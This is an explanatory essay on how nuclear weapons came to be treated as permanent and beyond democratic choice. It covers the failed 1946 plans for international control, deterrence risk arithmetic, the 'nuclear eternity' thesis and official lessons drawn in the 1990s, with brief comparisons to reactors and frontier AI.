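# How nuclear weapons and other high-risk technologies come to be treated as permanent and beyond democratic choice

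## What it means to treat a technology as permanent

Nuclear weapons get their explosive force from splitting or fusing atomic nuclei. Nine states have them: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. The most widely used estimate of their arsenals comes from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Its *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) puts the total at about 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles for potential use, and nearly all the rest were retired and awaiting dismantlement. About 4,012 were deployed with missiles and aircraft, including more than 2,000 on high alert.

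Nine states have nuclear weapons, and the other 184 members of the United Nations do not. Most of those 184 never showed any interest in getting them, and several gave up weapons programmes or finished arsenals, as Maguire, Evangelista and colleagues note in *Roundtable Review 15-17* (2023). The review discusses a book by Benoît Pelopidas, a political scientist at Sciences Po in Paris. A modern state can therefore do without nuclear weapons, yet in the nine states that have them, keeping them seldom looks like a decision that anyone is still making. In *The Birth of Nuclear Eternity* (2021), Pelopidas argues that nuclear weapons were once open to democratic choice and stopped being so at a particular time. Similar questions arise about nuclear reactors and frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI models at a given time and the computing infrastructure behind them.

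### Deterrence and the treaties

Governments that keep nuclear weapons justify them mainly by deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening retaliation. Deterrence works if a potential attacker believes that some of its victim's weapons would survive a first strike, that the victim would fire them, and that the likely damage would outweigh the gains. Because deterrence depends on these beliefs, van Buuren argues in *The democratic cost of nuclear weapons*, nobody can really know how hard an adversary is to deter, and governments with no effective defence against nuclear missiles have an incentive to assume the worst.

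That reasoning has no end date, because a government can use it to justify keeping its warheads as long as any rival keeps theirs. The absence of nuclear war since 1945 doesn't settle whether the threats worked, since nobody may have wanted to attack anyway or, as van Buuren stresses, people may have been lucky.

Two treaties differ on how long nuclear arsenals may last. The older is the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. It has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). L'Orient Today's *Failure of UN talks on nuclear nonproliferation* lists Israel, India and Pakistan as the notable absentees. Under the treaty, states that had tested a nuclear device before January 1967 count as nuclear-weapon states, and all other members promise never to acquire nuclear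 weapons. The nuclear-weapon states are the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. In return, the treaty guarantees all members access to peaceful nuclear technology, and its Article VI commits them to pursue negotiations on disarmament but sets no deadline.

Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty originally agreed to a term of 25 years, and in 1995 they extended it indefinitely. An early draft of the outcome document for the 2026 review conference stated that this extension does not imply indefinite possession of nuclear arsenals by the five members recognised as nuclear-weapon states. By the fourth revision, according to the United Nations account, that sentence had been removed, along with criticism of arsenal expansion and a call for a new treaty between the United States and Russia. The conference ended on 22 May without agreement, the third in a row to do so.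 The deletion changed nobody's legal duties, since the conference never adopted the draft and Article VI still binds, but it shows that even so modest a principle could be traded away in the search for consensus.

The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) has no such ambiguity. Its parties may not develop, test, produce, possess, stockpile, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or allow anyone to deploy them on their territory, according to the United Nations' *States Parties to Treaty on Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons to Hold Third*. The treaty entered into force in January 2021 and binds only the states that join. By the end of its first review conference in early December 2026, 75 states had joined and another 26 had signed without ratifying, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*. All nine nuclear-armed states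 boycotted the conference.

New START, the last binding limit on the two largest nuclear arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. The 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia allowed each side 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 missiles and bombers in total, including undeployed ones (Congressional Research Service, *Russia's Nuclear Weapons*). Russia had offered to keep observing the central limits for a year, but Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* that the United States never formally replied. Russia then announced that it would keep to the limits for as long as the United States did. Such restraint can hold for a while, but either government can drop it without breaking a treaty.

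### Naturalisation

Naturalisation is the process by which people come to see a human decision as a fact of the world that nobody chooses. Melissa Parke, who leads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, described something like it in March 2025, when she complained that too many people had resigned themselves to nuclear weapons as "a permanent fixture in our world" (The Astana Times, *Kazakhstan Leads Global Push for Nuclear Disarmament in New York*, 2025). Her remark doesn't measure public opinion, since she is a campaigner describing the mood she has to work against. But resignation is the right attitude to identify, because people can be resigned to something without liking it.

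Such an attitude can take hold even among people whose job is to discuss alternatives. *The Ideology of Nuclear Order* (Egeland, 2021) examines how diplomats talked at the United Nations in 2014 and 2015, when a growing group of states wanted a treaty banning nuclear weapons. Australia called its own step-by-step approach practical and pragmatic. The French delegation accused supporters of a ban of being ideological, and the Russian delegation spoke of a dangerous illusion. These speakers didn't have to praise nuclear weapons, because they presented their own policy as realism and the ban as part of a belief system, and a policy that passes for realism no longer has to be defended as a choice. They could still describe disarmament as a long-term vision, but one so distant that nothing done this year had to bring it closer.

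Egeland supports this with the record of the step-by-step approach. Its steps include bringing a test ban into force, ending the production of fissile material for warheads, and pledging not to use nuclear weapons first. He writes that after half a century, states had completed none of them.

Great-power rivalry could explain the failure to disarm without any appeal to ideology. Egeland counters that the rivalry rose and fell, and that even the end of the Cold War brought no major change in nuclear politics. This last claim seems too strong, since by his own account the number of warheads has dropped substantially from its 1986 peak. The drop suggests that governments can bargain over the size of an arsenal while treating its existence as settled. Naturalisation, where it occurs, may apply only to the arsenal's existence.

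### Lock-in

A technology is locked in when costs, incentives or dependence make it hard to abandon, whether or not people believe it is permanent. The obstacles can be money already committed, an industry's jobs and skills, or the fear of disarming while a rival does not. Economists also describe increasing returns, where each adoption of a technology makes the next more attractive.

On 19 November 2026 the presidents of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen and agreed to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks. Afterwards Donald Trump said, "Once you have the nuclear weapons, it's very hard to not have them", a remark that opens the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*. That morning he had told Fox News that "you only need about ten". Trump was describing lock-in, since he regards nearly the whole arsenal as surplus and still finds deep cuts hard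 to make. His account of the bargaining, reported in the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), shows part of the difficulty. He says he would love China to stop building, and China asks in return whether the United States will cut 2,000 weapons.

People can come to treat a very hard task as impossible without noticing, and the historical record is a useful check on this. In the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Daryl Kimball agrees that arms reduction is hard but points out that presidents as far back as Kennedy achieved it. Kimball also notes that no negotiations with either Russia or China are under way. A government that has not tried to negotiate reductions has little basis for saying they are impossible.

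### Why the two come apart

Naturalisation and lock-in can each exist without the other. Dismantling a warhead is routine work. Russia and the United States each hold more than 1,000 retired warheads and are gradually taking them apart (Kristensen and Korda, *World nuclear forces*, 2026). This does not prove that a state would lose little by disarming fully, because scrapping its last warhead, unlike retiring a surplus one, means giving up its deterrent. But a state with a small arsenal, no serious enemy and no ally relying on its protection could scrap its weapons and lose little. If its citizens still found the idea unthinkable because the weapons had always been there, that would be naturalisation with hardly any lock-in. Specialists also have trouble picturing the alternative. *A hard story to tell* (Vaughan, 2025) finds that the academic field of International Relations struggles to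 imagine a disarmed world.

The Sentinel missile is closer to the opposite case. The United States is developing it to replace its current land-based long-range missile, the Minuteman III. Kristensen and Korda put its cost at about 81 per cent above the original projections and its delay at four years or more, so the old missile must now serve until at least 2050. They add that officials dismissed apparently viable and potentially far cheaper options before approving the programme. Korda is a party to this dispute, having co-written a 2025 report that called Sentinel a boondoggle in its title. The programme continues despite public criticism. Even so, the arsenal itself can remain naturalised, because people can argue over which missile to buy, or whether to keep land-based missiles at all, without questioning whether to have nuclear weapons.

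Evidence and open argument might be enough to change course if the only obstacle is the belief that a technology is permanent. If the obstacle is lock-in, even after everyone is persuaded, somebody still has to pay for giving up the technology or get the rival to give it up too. In practice, belief and lock-in probably reinforce each other. A government that expects to have nuclear weapons in 2080 will order equipment meant to last until then, and the order becomes a reason to expect to have them.

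### Democratic choice

Democratic choice is the public's ability to choose between real alternatives, with adequate information, and to reverse the choice later. In his roundtable reply to reviewers, Pelopidas stresses the need for a clear series of alternatives, each resting on consistent justifications. Voters have no alternatives when every serious party promises the same arsenal. The range of options was once much wider. Egeland recalls that scholars and diplomats of the 1940s and 1950s proposed comprehensive disarmament, shared international ownership of the weapons, and even world government.

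Almost every nuclear state discloses little about its weapons. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) observe that each country closely guards the exact size of its arsenal, so outsiders have to estimate it. Van Buuren adds that governments also hide costs and the risk of accidents, and names France and the United States as the only nuclear states that publish their warhead numbers. But SIPRI reports that in March 2026 Emmanuel Macron ordered an increase in the French arsenal and that France would no longer disclose its size. When New START ended, the public also lost the official declarations of how many strategic weapons the United States and Russia had deployed.

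Reversibility means that a vote to keep nuclear weapons must leave later voters able to get rid of them by vote. Possessing the weapons can meet this condition, at least in principle, but no later vote can undo a nuclear war.

None of this implies that a free public would disarm. If citizens heard the case for giving up the bomb, knew what it cost and what could go wrong, voted to keep it, and could revisit the decision ten years later, the weapon would be popular but not naturalised. People can also dislike an arsenal without ever thinking of it as something they could refuse. Opinion polls are therefore weak evidence either way. Their results also depend on the wording of the questions. Beatrice Heuser, one of the roundtable's reviewers, agrees with Pelopidas on this and observes that it applies to the polls commissioned for his book too.

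Naturalisation also differs from true impossibility. Nobody can erase the knowledge of how fission works, but most of the 184 states without the bomb live with that knowledge without building weapons. *The arsenal and the ballot box*, a longer article by van Buuren, makes a similar distinction. It argues that nuclear war is so fast and destructive that no public could adequately control it, whatever the policy, but that secrecy and the concentration of power in the executive rest on assumptions about what deterrence requires, and governments could adopt different ones.

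Claims of impossibility also have implications that can be checked. Bertrand Goldschmidt, a chemist who long advised the French government on nuclear matters, liked to say that the spread of nuclear weapons, like adolescent sexuality, could be slowed but never stopped. If so, states without the bomb should have some special reason for lacking it. Experts usually offer three: the state could not build one, it suffered a shock such as a preventive war, or it is protected by an ally's nuclear weapons. Evangelista reports that Pelopidas compared cases and found that most states without nuclear weapons fit none of these explanations. This is strong evidence against inevitable spread, but weaker evidence about whether states can give up weapons they already have, because a state that never built an arsenal has not had to dismantle one.

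### Four questions for each case

Because naturalisation and lock-in can look alike from outside, it helps to put the same questions to every technology and every country.

1. Who decided, and when? A technology that seems to have always been there usually has a date, and often a short list of people in a room.
2. Which alternatives did they consider? If officials once weighed doing without the technology and their successors never did, that suggests naturalisation, unless the alternative had really disappeared in the meantime.
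3. What made reversal costly? The answer identifies the lock-in, and it should name something definite, such as a contract, a workforce, an ally or a rival.
4. Did reversal happen? One country that gave the technology up is enough to refute the claim that nobody can, though others may face much higher costs.

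## 1945 to 1949: the failure to place the atomic bomb under international control

In 1946 governments still argued in public over whether any country should have the atomic bomb. The United States, the only country that had it, offered to hand its bombs and factories over to an international authority, and the Soviet Union proposed a worldwide ban. By the end of 1949 both proposals had failed and both countries had the bomb. The weapon remained even though governments had considered alternatives.

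### The warnings

Before the United States had a bomb, officials in Washington already expected an arms race. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran wartime scientific research for the government, estimated that the American and British lead would last three or four years at most, according to *The Manhattan Project*, an official history. They thought only international agreements against secret research and surprise attack could provide security. A wartime *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* warned that Russia might build up its own position in secret, leading to a clash "say 20 years from now".

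The Danish physicist Niels Bohr wanted to bring the Soviet Union in as a partner while the bomb was still under development. According to Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), Bohr persuaded Roosevelt, but Churchill distrusted the Soviets and blocked the plan. Ord thinks that, in hindsight, the plan had little downside, because Soviet spies were already getting the secrets Churchill wanted to protect.

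Within two weeks of Harry Truman becoming president, Secretary of War Henry Stimson warned him about the dangers of the atomic bomb. In a memorandum for their meeting on 25 April 1945, Stimson (1945) wrote that a small nation might one day build an atomic bomb in secret and conquer a much larger one within days, and that "civilization might be completely destroyed". In June, a committee of project scientists in Chicago, chaired by James Franck, predicted in the Metallurgical Laboratory's *Report of the Committee on Political and Social Problems* (1945) that the American monopoly would last only a few years and that an arms race was certain without effective international control. They also advised against a surprise attack on Japan. According to the Nuclear Museum, they preferred a demonstration in an uninhabited area, partly because it would make a later agreement easier to reach.

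After Hiroshima, Stimson changed his mind about the Soviet Union. In July he had asked Truman whether it could be safe to share the bomb with a police state. In his *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* of 11 September, he still wanted the Soviet system to change but no longer thought the United States could use the bomb to change it. His deputy, Patterson, supported him. *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman* summarised the proposal, under which Washington would first consult Britain and then approach Moscow directly about limiting the bomb as an instrument of war.

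Truman told Stimson that he agreed, but never fully committed. On 3 October he asked Congress to support international arrangements for renouncing the bomb, and named Britain and Canada as the first partners for talks, leaving out the Soviet Union. He also had little public support for anything bolder. The US Department of Energy cites polls from late September in which about 70 per cent of the public and over 90 per cent of the congressmen questioned opposed sharing atomic secrets with other nations. These polls make it hard to argue that leaders kept the bomb against the people's will, although respondents were asked about secrets and could have opposed sharing them while favouring a treaty that bound everyone.

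### A plan to own the dangerous part

In January 1946 the State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson, which appointed five consultants under David Lilienthal, the head of a public power company. Robert Oppenheimer was their physicist. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) first considered outlawing the bomb and sending inspectors to check compliance, and unanimously concluded that this would fail.

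Barnard and colleagues pointed out that producing atomic energy for power and producing it for bombs involve mostly the same steps, so only good faith keeps a country with a large civilian programme from quickly building a weapon. Inspectors would therefore have to watch every stage from the mine onwards and know the work as well as the people doing it. Barnard and colleagues cited an estimate of 300 inspectors for a single uranium diffusion plant. They doubted that able scientists would take such a dreary job, or that any country, including their own, would put up with foreigners questioning its citizens. Worst of all, a nation that suspected its rival of cheating would have a strong reason to cheat first.

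The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed taking the dangerous activities out of national control. An Atomic Development Authority would control the world's uranium, run the plants that made fissile material, and do the research. Countries could still use small reactors and radioactive tracers under licence. Inspection would become much simpler, because anyone else running a dangerous plant would be breaking the agreement, whatever they said the plant was for.

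This design relied on uranium being both indispensable and controllable. It was indispensable, but control was more doubtful. Ord notes that the United States and Britain held about 90 per cent of the world's high-grade ore by the end of the war, but that low-grade ore was too abundant for anyone to control in the long run.

The consultants said they had hurried because they wanted a plan before the arms race "attains such momentum that it cannot be stopped". They made this forecast of lock-in when only one country had the bomb. The Secretary of State published the report as a basis for informed public discussion, so for a few months in 1946 citizens could read a detailed official plan for a world in which no nation owned nuclear weapons.

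### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier and adviser to presidents, to negotiate. Baruch kept most of the plan, but made one major change by insisting on enforcement. The consultants had deliberately left it out to avoid suggesting that they mistrusted the Soviet Union, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. In *The Baruch Plan*, his speech to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946, Baruch called for swift and certain punishment of violators and said that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to use its veto to protect violators.

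Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a convention that banned making, possessing or using atomic weapons. According to the press report *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, states would destroy their stocks within three months and pass laws against violations within six. They would discuss how to ensure compliance only after that, and the veto would stay. In July Gromyko told a private meeting that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*.

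Moscow later softened its language. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* cites documents from Stalin's files showing that in November he approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. One of his scientific advisers had complained that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to reject verification altogether. The Wilson Center does not take this as proof that Stalin wanted an agreement, because in August 1945 he had launched a crash programme to build the bomb, and he also wanted to deny the Americans any political gain from their monopoly. In October a Soviet diplomat, A. A. Sobolev, had privately told an aide to Baruch that his government wanted to pursue its own policies without outside interference or control.

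The Americans were hardly more flexible. Officials disagreed about the veto but, according to the Department of Energy, never considered concessions on the proposal as a whole. On 30 December the commission adopted a report based on Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). The Soviet veto in the Security Council made the vote worthless. In 1948 the United States proposed suspending the commission's work. According to the United Nations record, the Ukrainian delegate told the Security Council that this was an attempt to wreck the whole effort. On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in Kazakhstan, four years after Hiroshima and about when Bush and Conant had predicted.

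### Who would have disarmed first

Both plans would have eliminated national arsenals, but they differed over the order of steps, which determined who would be exposed if the other side cheated.

Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have made its concessions early and the United States late. Moscow would have had to open its territory to geological surveys, put its uranium under foreign control, drop its bomb project and give up the protection of its veto. The United States would have handed over information in stages, and then its plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford. It would have stopped making bombs and disposed of the existing ones only once the whole system, including punishments, was working, and nobody set a date for that. Acheson's committee stressed that the American government would decide when to stop production, based on its own security. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*,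 as the consultants' work became known, reassured American readers that the country would be in a favourable position if the plan broke down halfway.

Gromyko's convention reversed the order. It would have required the United States to destroy its bombs within three months in exchange for a Soviet promise not to build any, with no agreed way to check compliance. A Soviet draft directive of November 1948 still described production quotas as useless unless atomic weapons were prohibited first.

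The American proposal was the more serious attempt at a working system because it dealt with verification, which the Soviet proposal put off. But the reassurance that made the American proposal acceptable in Washington gave Stalin a reason to refuse it. Baruch also admitted that while a country starting from nothing might need several years to make a bomb, the final arrangement could shorten that time. Once the authority had plants around the world, a government that seized a plant might need only twelve months, or less if it had prepared in secret.

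### Was better information the missing piece?

*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article in the *European Journal of International Relations*, uses the history of the bomb to explain how people adopt a technology that could destroy them and then cannot get rid of it. It builds on the work of the late political scientist Nathan Sears. International Relations scholars say that leaders "securitise" an issue when they persuade others that it threatens survival, usually that of their own nation, and so justifies extraordinary measures. Macrosecuritisation does this on a larger scale, and Sears applied the concept to dangers facing humanity as a whole. He asked why great powers so often fail to treat such dangers as threats to humanity, and found that in times of rivalry they tend to treat them as threats to the nation instead. A government that sees the bomb as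 a threat to humanity has reason to give it up, whereas one that sees a threat to the nation has reason to build more. The two views still compete, and Lewis Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, describes existential security as an emerging rival to national security.

The article's first premise is the Collingridge dilemma, named after the British scholar David Collingridge. While a technology is young, people can change it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, they have built so much around it that change is slow and expensive. The article argues that the bomb followed this pattern. In 1945 people disagreed about whether it endangered humanity and how to respond. Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered giving up the weapon. When the danger became obvious to nearly everyone,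 armies and alliances already depended on the bomb.

The years from 1945 to 1949 fit this only in part. Truman had Stimson's warning in his first month, and the consultants told his government plainly that an arms race was starting. But they did not know what the race would produce. Neither government had yet seen hydrogen bombs or thousands of missiles, and scientists did not describe the climatic effects of a large nuclear war until the 1980s. Such knowledge might have persuaded Truman to take more risks for an agreement. Its effect on Stalin is harder to judge. A more frightening bomb would also have made the American monopoly more frightening, and knowing more about the bomb's effects would not have helped either man judge whether the other would keep his word.

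Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building the bomb. The Wilson Center quotes him adding that Stalin understood that Truman would not give up his, which weakens the first remark a little because it makes Stalin's refusal depend partly on Truman's. If there was a real opening, it probably came in 1944, with Bohr's plan. Nobody had yet used the weapon, and by Ord's account the Soviet project had only about 20 scientists when it restarted in 1943. By 1946 distrust was enough to defeat abolition, even though the physical obstacles were still small, since one country had a few bombs and the other had none. Lock-in can therefore begin well before there is much to dismantle.

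### Rare disasters and later generations

Distrust explains 1946 better than it explains the following decades, when the danger was well known and relations between the two powers sometimes improved. The article's second premise is meant to explain that longer period. It draws on what the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener calls the "tragedy of the uncommons", in which people neglect very rare, very large catastrophes because they have no recent experience of them. Much of the harm from a nuclear war would also fall on people not yet born. Rendall (2022) sets out this reasoning in detail in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*. He calls deterrence a "front-loaded good" because people enjoy its benefits now and leave much of the expected harm to later generations.

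A politician and a historian could look at the same risk and reach different conclusions because they consider different lengths of time. If the chance of nuclear war in any year is p, the chance of at least one war in n years is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At a constant 1 per cent a year, the chance is about 5 per cent over a five-year term of office and 63 per cent over a century. At 0.1 per cent a year, it is 0.5 per cent over the term and about 10 per cent over the century. In either case, a leader who ignores the problem will probably leave office before a war starts.

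Nobody knows the yearly probability of nuclear war. Rendall thinks it is likely to be closer to one in a hundred than one in a million, which is still a wide range. The record since 1945 doesn't narrow it much. At a yearly risk of 1 per cent, the world would have had a 44 per cent chance of getting through the 81 years to 2026 without a nuclear war, and at 0.1 per cent it would have had a 92 per cent chance.

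The annual risk need not be constant either. Rendall calls nuclear war nearly certain in the long run if nothing changes, which is correct if the risk stays fixed at any level above zero. But if it started at 1 per cent a year and halved every ten years, the total chance of a war over all future time would be about 14 per cent. The case for eventual catastrophe therefore depends on whether governments can keep lowering the risk while they keep the weapons. Rendall doubts that deterrence can be made to work forever, though he accepts that politics or technology may one day make the weapons irrelevant.

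Surveys give some reason to doubt that people simply overlook rare disasters. In two American online surveys from 2018, respondents put their chance of being affected by a nuclear attack in their lifetime at close to 50 per cent, though they were probably thinking of terrorism as well as war. In Russian surveys between 2015 and 2018, three quarters or more agreed that a nuclear war with NATO would lead to human extinction. Yet neither public ranks the issue near the top of its concerns. In a study of students at the University of New Hampshire in the 1980s, 44 per cent thought nuclear war before 2000 was at least as likely as not. More than half were active in some social or political cause, but only 12 per cent were active on the nuclear arms race.

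When Howard Schuman and his colleagues asked Americans in the 1980s why they hadn't named nuclear war as the country's most important problem, the most common explanation was that it was a worry for the distant future, while unemployment, inflation and budget cuts were immediate problems. Others said they could do nothing about it. Rendall reports something similar for multilateral disarmament. Both Americans and Russians tend to consider it desirable but not feasible, largely because they expect other countries to obstruct it.

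Being polled about nuclear war may itself cause some of the fear that people report. Rendall mentions research in which 80 per cent of Europeans said that the prospect frightened them, but 39 per cent agreed, at least in part, that they had never seriously worried about it. Still, if people's high estimates of its likelihood are even roughly sincere, they can't be neglecting the danger because they think it improbable. A sense that nothing can be done, which is close to naturalisation, then explains their neglect better than the rarity of nuclear war does. That sense may also be partly accurate, as it was in 1946, when no government could have abolished the bomb alone.

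The article draws a parallel with solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by spraying reflective sulphates into the upper atmosphere. Governments that relied on it might feel free to go on emitting greenhouse gases. If a war or a pandemic then stopped the spraying, temperatures could rise sharply. Such an interruption would be unlikely in any one year, so each government would have a reason to continue, and the world would have exchanged a serious, steady problem for a rarer and much worse one. The incentives are comparable, but governments could wind down the spraying gradually if they also removed the carbon, whereas a state that gives up its last warhead has to trust its rivals from then on. The article also suggests, more tentatively, that AI could follow the same pattern.

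### Does deterrence repay the risk?

All this assumes that nuclear weapons prevent major wars, and Rendall is cautious about that. He cites the political scientist Bear Braumoeller for the view that the absence of great-power wars since 1945 could be chance. Such wars have occurred about twice a century in the modern era. At that rate, roughly 2 per cent a year, the chance of 81 years without one is about one in five, which is low but not remarkable.

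A generous assumption is that deterrence alone has cut great-power wars from two a century to none. If the risk of nuclear war is 1 per cent a year, the world then avoids two conventional wars for every nuclear war it eventually suffers, and deterrence saves lives only if the nuclear war kills fewer than twice as many people as a conventional one. At 0.1 per cent a year, the ratio is twenty to one. The Second World War killed roughly 70 million people. If each conventional war killed that many, the break-even point would be 140 million deaths at the higher risk and 1.4 billion at the lower. An all-out nuclear war could plausibly kill more than 140 million people. Whether it would kill more than 1.4 billion depends mostly on how far the soot from burning cities would cool the climate and ruin harvests, and Ord points out that nobody knows how bad that would be.

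Deterrence could therefore be worthwhile at the low end of the plausible risks, but probably isn't at the high end. The calculation also leaves out any damage that outlasts the war, and Rendall's argument about later generations is strongest on that point. If the yearly risk is constant, people alive today bear their full share of the chance of dying in a nuclear war, but later generations would inherit the ruined world. In an earlier paper, *Nuclear weapons and intergenerational exploitation*, Rendall writes that deterrence, if it works as its defenders claim, gives the living a better chance of dying a natural death, while each generation after the war has to deal with the damage.

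## How a world without nuclear weapons dropped out of planning

By 1949, governments had failed to place the bomb under international control, but few people concluded that it would last forever. RAND's *Perspective on Nuclear Energy* describes an early belief that continued nuclear arms would turn democracies into garrison states and end in "the inevitable holocaust". People who believed this were unlikely to expect nuclear weapons to be an ordinary part of life a century later.

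In *The Birth of Nuclear Eternity*, Pelopidas argues that people came to see nuclear weapons as permanent only in the 1960s. He argues that the range of possible political futures shrank considerably in that decade, though it is usually remembered for emancipation. He calls the result nuclear eternity, the idea that no future without nuclear weapons is conceivable.

### Three shapes of the future

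Nuclear eternity can arise without anyone declaring the weapons eternal. Pelopidas describes three ways of imagining the future that produce it: a future without nuclear weapons may be absent, inconsistent or disconnected from the present.

When planning leaves out a world without nuclear weapons, people see nuclear weapons in every future they imagine. *Producing Collapse* (Mian and Pelopidas, 2022) quotes a September 1967 speech in which Robert McNamara, the American secretary of defence, warned of such a future. "Every future age of man will be an atomic age," he said, and the permanent possibility of thermonuclear war would overshadow it.

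The label "inconsistent" suggests a future that people profess while making plans that contradict it. Barack Obama's policy is a fair example. In Prague in April 2009, as Egeland recalls, he committed the United States to seeking a world without nuclear weapons. His government then planned new submarines, bombers and missiles that would serve for decades. A country can logically seek abolition while keeping its weapons until others agree to give up theirs, but only the replacement programmes had budgets and delivery dates.

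A disconnected future is one in which nuclear weapons are gone, but nobody explains how the world got rid of them, or the explanation requires an unprecedented upheaval. In 2008 four retired American statesmen, George Shultz, William Perry, Henry Kissinger and Sam Nunn, wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that abolition was like the top of a very tall mountain, still out of sight. They recommended climbing to where the top would be easier to see, but set no date for reaching it, so governments had no deadline to meet.

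Pelopidas finds similar assumptions in popular fiction. *Post-nuclear worldmaking and counter-hegemony* (Vaughan, 2024) cites his example of the television series *Battlestar Galactica*, where societies destroy themselves with nuclear weapons and then inevitably build them again.

### Did the future close in the 1960s?

The early 1960s seem at first like the wrong date for the change, because in September 1961 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on principles for general and complete disarmament. This would have abolished nuclear arsenals along with most other armed forces. In 1962 each presented a draft treaty in Geneva. The first stage of the Soviet draft would have eliminated the missiles and bombers that carry nuclear weapons, while the first stage of the American draft would have cut them by 30 per cent and left the rest for later. As in 1946, the two sides disagreed about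 which of them would be vulnerable during disarmament.

It is unclear how seriously either government took these drafts. Sliwon (2015), in *Lessons Learned*, calls nuclear disarmament the most desirable objective of arms control since the weapons were invented, but also the most contentious. *Nuclear Disarmament*, a critical assessment of the idea, compares the leaders who endorsed it to Augustine, who prayed to be made pure, but not yet. If the drafts were mostly propaganda, their disappearance did less to rule out disarmament than it seems to have done.

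Egeland writes that in the late 1950s and early 1960s American security officials settled on a middle course between unrestrained nuclear competition and abolition under a world government. They would rely on deterrence, cautious limits on weapons, and promises to protect allies. Arms control was also becoming a profession. The editor of *Arms Control* (1960), a special issue of the journal *Daedalus*, remarked that nobody could have assembled papers of that range and quality a year earlier.

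McNamara's budgets show how officials can narrow the options under discussion even when they can imagine others. According to Mian and Pelopidas, he estimated in 1964 that about 400 weapons would be enough to destroy the Soviet Union as a national society. The American stockpile peaked at more than 31,000 in 1967. Egeland, drawing on Pelopidas, reports that McNamara consistently asked Congress for more nuclear weapons than he thought necessary because he expected to lose credibility if he asked for fewer. His public requests were therefore a misleading guide to the range of sensible policies.

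The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 fits Pelopidas's date better than the drafts of 1962 do. The United States and the Soviet Union, which co-chaired the negotiations, were at first reluctant to mention disarmament. They accepted Article VI only after several other states made clear they would not join a treaty that formally made them second-class forever. The article's phrase "at an early date" applies to ending the arms race but not to disarmament. According to Egeland, many leaders of non-nuclear states doubted the article's promise from the start.

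Thirty years after Hiroshima, the physicist Bernard Feld complained in *Nuclear proliferation* that historians and social scientists now dismissed his and his colleagues' proposals from the late 1940s as politically naive or irrelevant.

Mikhail Gorbachev's proposal of 15 January 1986 to abolish all nuclear weapons by 2000 is the main difficulty for Pelopidas's date. The Nautilus Institute's *Nuclear Abolition Scenarios* notes that it remains unclear how the proposal came about or what the Soviet military would have done if other governments had accepted it. Still, the leader of a superpower had conceived of abolition, so the 1960s look more like the time when it dropped out of routine planning than the time when it became unthinkable.

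### What officials learned from the 1990s

The end of the Cold War gave governments a chance to reconsider nuclear weapons. They cut the world's arsenals from 58,336 warheads in 1989 to 26,095 in 1998, by the count used in *How dawn turned into dusk* (Pelopidas, Taha and Vaughan, 2024). In the same years, three events surprised most experts. Inspectors uncovered a secret weapons programme in Iraq, the Soviet Union broke up and left nuclear weapons in four new states, and South Africa revealed that it had built six bombs and dismantled them.

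Pelopidas, Taha and Vaughan ask which of these events people expected to happen again. They check three explanations against press reports, intelligence and policy documents, academic work and interviews. If officials had simply learned from experience, they would have treated all three events as repeatable. If they had planned for the worst, they would have prepared for another nuclear state to break up. Pakistan, which was completing its weapons programme, had seen three successful military coups in four decades. From 1998 all of Britain's nuclear weapons were based in Scotland, where a pro-independence party that opposed the bomb was gaining support.

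The record matches neither explanation. Officials treated Iraq as the sign of what was to come. The 1987 National Security Strategy of the United States mentioned the spread of nuclear and similar weapons three times in 41 pages, and the 1991 edition did so 31 times in 34 pages. But William Perry, the defence secretary from 1994 to 1997, told the researchers that he knew of nobody who had seriously considered another break-up or another unilateral disarmament. Commentators called the South African programme a unique product of apartheid and drew lessons from it about stopping the spread of weapons. Pelopidas, Taha and Vaughan use the term "non-proliferation timescaping" for this practice of assigning events to the past or the future according to whether they suited a policy of stopping new states from getting the bomb.

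The three researchers' claim that none of the events has recurred in three decades is hard to accept in the case of Iraq. Libya, also a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, ran a secret weapons programme until 2003, and North Korea, a former member, tested a bomb in 2006. Officials who expected more cases like Iraq were roughly right. They also had some reason to think South Africa was a poor guide for Washington or Moscow, since it had only six bombs and no nuclear-armed rival.

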